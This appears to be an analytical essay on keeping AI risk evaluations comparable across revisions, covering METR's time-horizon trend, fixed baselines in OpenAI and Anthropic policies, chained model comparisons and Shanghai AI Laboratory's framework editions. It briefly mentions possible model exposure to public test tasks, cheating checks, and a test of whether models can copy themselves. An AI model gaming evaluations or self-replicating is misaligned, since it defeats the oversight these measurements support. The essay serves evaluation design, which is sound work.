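*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis from late 2026 by the pseudonymous writer ErnestScribbler, suggests that a threat modeller can carry doubling times from one version to the next more safely than individual horizons. Allowing for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks changed doubling times by less than 10 per cent in every variation. Counting the people who tried a task and failed raised individual horizons by 28 to 47 per cent, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

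If every human time is too long by a factor c, so is every horizon. A doubling time depends only on the ratio between two horizons, so c cancels. The January revision changed the doubling time because it lowered the horizons of older models and raised those of newer ones. A similar distortion could arise if METR recruited stronger professionals for the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler could not check without more data.

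Even if a doubling time is reliable, the doublings may not be equally large steps. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between tasks that take humans two minutes and those that take 30, but rose almost steadily elsewhere. A jump from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold. A developer that schedules its reviews by doublings would hold several in quick succession while its models improved from two minutes to 30, then review less often once each doubling was a larger advance.

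### Baselines fixed in 2021 and 2023

Changing the baseline can disturb a comparison as much as changing the tasks. Some developers avoid this by tying the baseline to a fixed date. For known biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI uses the tools available in 2021 as its baseline. For novel ones, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the example of a baseline world that has only the best AI models of 2023.

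These baselines differ in the tools they cover as well as in the year. OpenAI's covers all tools, so a biological design program from 2024 is not part of it. If an assistant helps a novice use that program, the resulting help should count in full. Anthropic's example limits only the AI models, and leaves unclear whether a specialised biological tool counts as one. Some thresholds have no year. OpenAI's lowest tier for these weapons compares the model with public information or search engines without giving a year, and Anthropic's threshold for known weapons doesn't give one either.

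Comparing each new model with a fixed date keeps a risk on the record after it has become familiar. Suppose novices with the tools of 2021 would succeed in 0.05 per cent of attempts, and the new AI model in the invented example raises this to 0.3 per cent. If its successor also gives 0.3 per cent, a company that compares it only with the previous model could report that the release creates no new risk, even though novices are still six times as likely to succeed as they were with the tools of 2021.

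Both answers are correct, and a developer needs both. It can use the comparison with the previous model to judge what one release changes, given that attackers can already use the older model, and the comparison with 2021 to judge how strong the safeguards as a whole must be.

The fixed baseline becomes harder to test every year. The laboratory trial of mid-2025 compared people who had AI with people who had only the internet as it was in 2025. To reproduce the conditions of 2021, researchers would have to block newer tutorials, newer software and AI-written answers in search engines. They would also need novices who had never learned anything relevant from a chat assistant. As AI use spreads, such people become scarcer and less typical, so the two groups may differ for reasons unrelated to the tools.

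Taking assistants away from regular AI users doesn't solve this. These users may remember things an assistant taught them, which would make the group without AI look too capable and AI's contribution look too small. They may also have lost the habit of searching and reading for themselves, which would have the opposite effect. Researchers can't easily tell which error is larger.

Historical records remain usable for longer than experimental groups. Anthropic compares the present pace of AI progress partly with the fastest pace it has observed, over at least three generations of models, before AI contributed much to the research. That record will remain available, but the company must also estimate the pace it would expect today without AI's help, and fewer and fewer teams work without it. Developers can create a similar record from a one-off experiment by keeping the raw results, the tasks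 and a full description of the equipment. A later comparison with an old group is still weaker than a new randomized trial, because the participants and the laboratory will have changed.

### Comparing each model with the last

Researchers can also drop the no-AI baseline and compare a newer AI model with an older one. METR did this in its software pilot, where the newer model made people about 1.8 times as fast. Participants can all be ordinary AI users, so recruitment should stay practical for years.

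A series of such comparisons can replace a fixed baseline if the developer multiplies the results. Three successive 1.8-fold improvements would give a total improvement of about 5.8-fold, even though no participant worked without AI. This keeps small improvements from going unnoticed, as long as the developer publishes the running total.

Errors also accumulate. If the errors in each comparison are independent, with a standard error of s on a logarithmic scale, the total after n comparisons has a standard error of s√n. When s is 0.2, one comparison is accurate to within a factor of about 1.5 at 95 per cent confidence, and a chain of four to within a factor of about 2.2. A mistake that repeats in the same direction would add up faster. The method also requires access to the previous model, and tasks that are not trivial for either model.

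### What each method costs

Developers can keep part of an assessment the same while the rest changes. For example, a developer might assess one scenario in its threat model, such as a novice who wants to copy a known agent, in the same way every time. It can then add or drop other scenarios and still compare the results for that one over time.

METR's revision left a core of this kind. Of the original 170 tasks, it removed 15 and updated 53, so 102 stayed the same and made up 45 per cent of the new set. Results on those tasks alone would be directly comparable. But a core becomes less useful as AI improves, because the strongest models solve nearly all of it. Developers also have more time to train on the tasks, deliberately or not. When METR left out the tasks that it had made public, Opus 4.6's time horizon fell by 40 per cent, to just over seven hours. Anthropic told METR that it had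 not trained the model on them, and METR thought the model was probably just good at that type of task, but keeping the core secret would have avoided the question.

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into one scale, so no single set of tasks has to stay useful indefinitely. It can link an old benchmark to a new one if enough AI models have taken both. The drawback for threat modellers is that a general index may barely move when a model gains one dangerous skill.

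Version numbers and change logs take the least work. METR lets readers of its page switch between versions 1.0 and 1.1, and lists each addition and correction by date. The correction of March 2026 changed many results while the version number stayed at 1.1, so a citation of "Time Horizon 1.1" without a date could refer to either set of figures. Readers can use a change log to see when results need careful comparison, but not to convert old results into new ones.

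Re-scoring older AI models with the new method makes their results comparable, but it is slow. METR reports that one evaluation involves about 1,000 runs and usually takes at least one to two weeks, including checks for cheating. Older models can also become unavailable. METR tested an early GPT-4 and o1-preview on the new tasks before their developer withdrew them, although the new software was not yet ready. Developers could make re-scoring easier by keeping retired models available to evaluators.

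| Method | What it makes possible | Main cost | Where it breaks down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable core with a changing part | Direct comparison on the core | Testing time spent on familiar tasks | AI solves the core, or the tasks leak |
| Version numbers and change log | Readers know which results belong together | Little, beyond careful records | Old results still need converting |
| Re-scoring older AI models | One scale for old and new models | Weeks of work for each model | Old models are no longer available |
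| Running both methods in parallel | Separates the effect of the method from that of AI | Roughly double the testing during the change | The old method can no longer distinguish between models |

These methods work best together. A developer could number each version of its threat model, keep one core scenario, and apply both the old and new assessment methods to one AI model from before the change and one from after it. That would fill the four cells without re-scoring every model the developer has released. Re-scoring under a revised threat model can also be cheaper than repeating laboratory work, because analysts can often reuse old test results and change only the assumptions about attackers or defences.

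A company that promises stronger safeguards at a certain test score should specify the version of the test and decide in advance what happens if a revision moves a model across the threshold. It could treat the threshold as crossed if either version puts the model above it. This would remove one way to weaken a commitment during an update, a concern critics have raised about developers' revisions. The rule would sometimes lead to unnecessary safeguards, but only until the company had finished comparing the two versions.

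### Shanghai AI Laboratory's two editions

Shanghai AI Laboratory's risk reports show how much an assessment can change between editions even when the framework keeps its name. The first edition of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, from July 2025, sorted AI models into green, yellow and red zones across seven areas of risk. Version 1.5, from February 2026, covered five of those areas and added more complex cyberattack scenarios and a test of whether models could copy themselves with limited resources.

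The zones mean the same thing in each edition, but the scores used to assign them are not comparable across editions. If a newer model falls in a worse zone for cyberattacks, the cause could be the model itself or the harder scenarios. Telling these apart would require running both sets of tests on the same model.

Biological and chemical risks are one of the two areas missing from version 1.5. In 2025, the laboratory could not rule out that most of the models it tested had reached the yellow zone, an early warning level, for these risks. A reader in 2026 cannot tell from version 1.5 whether newer models have moved closer to the red zone.
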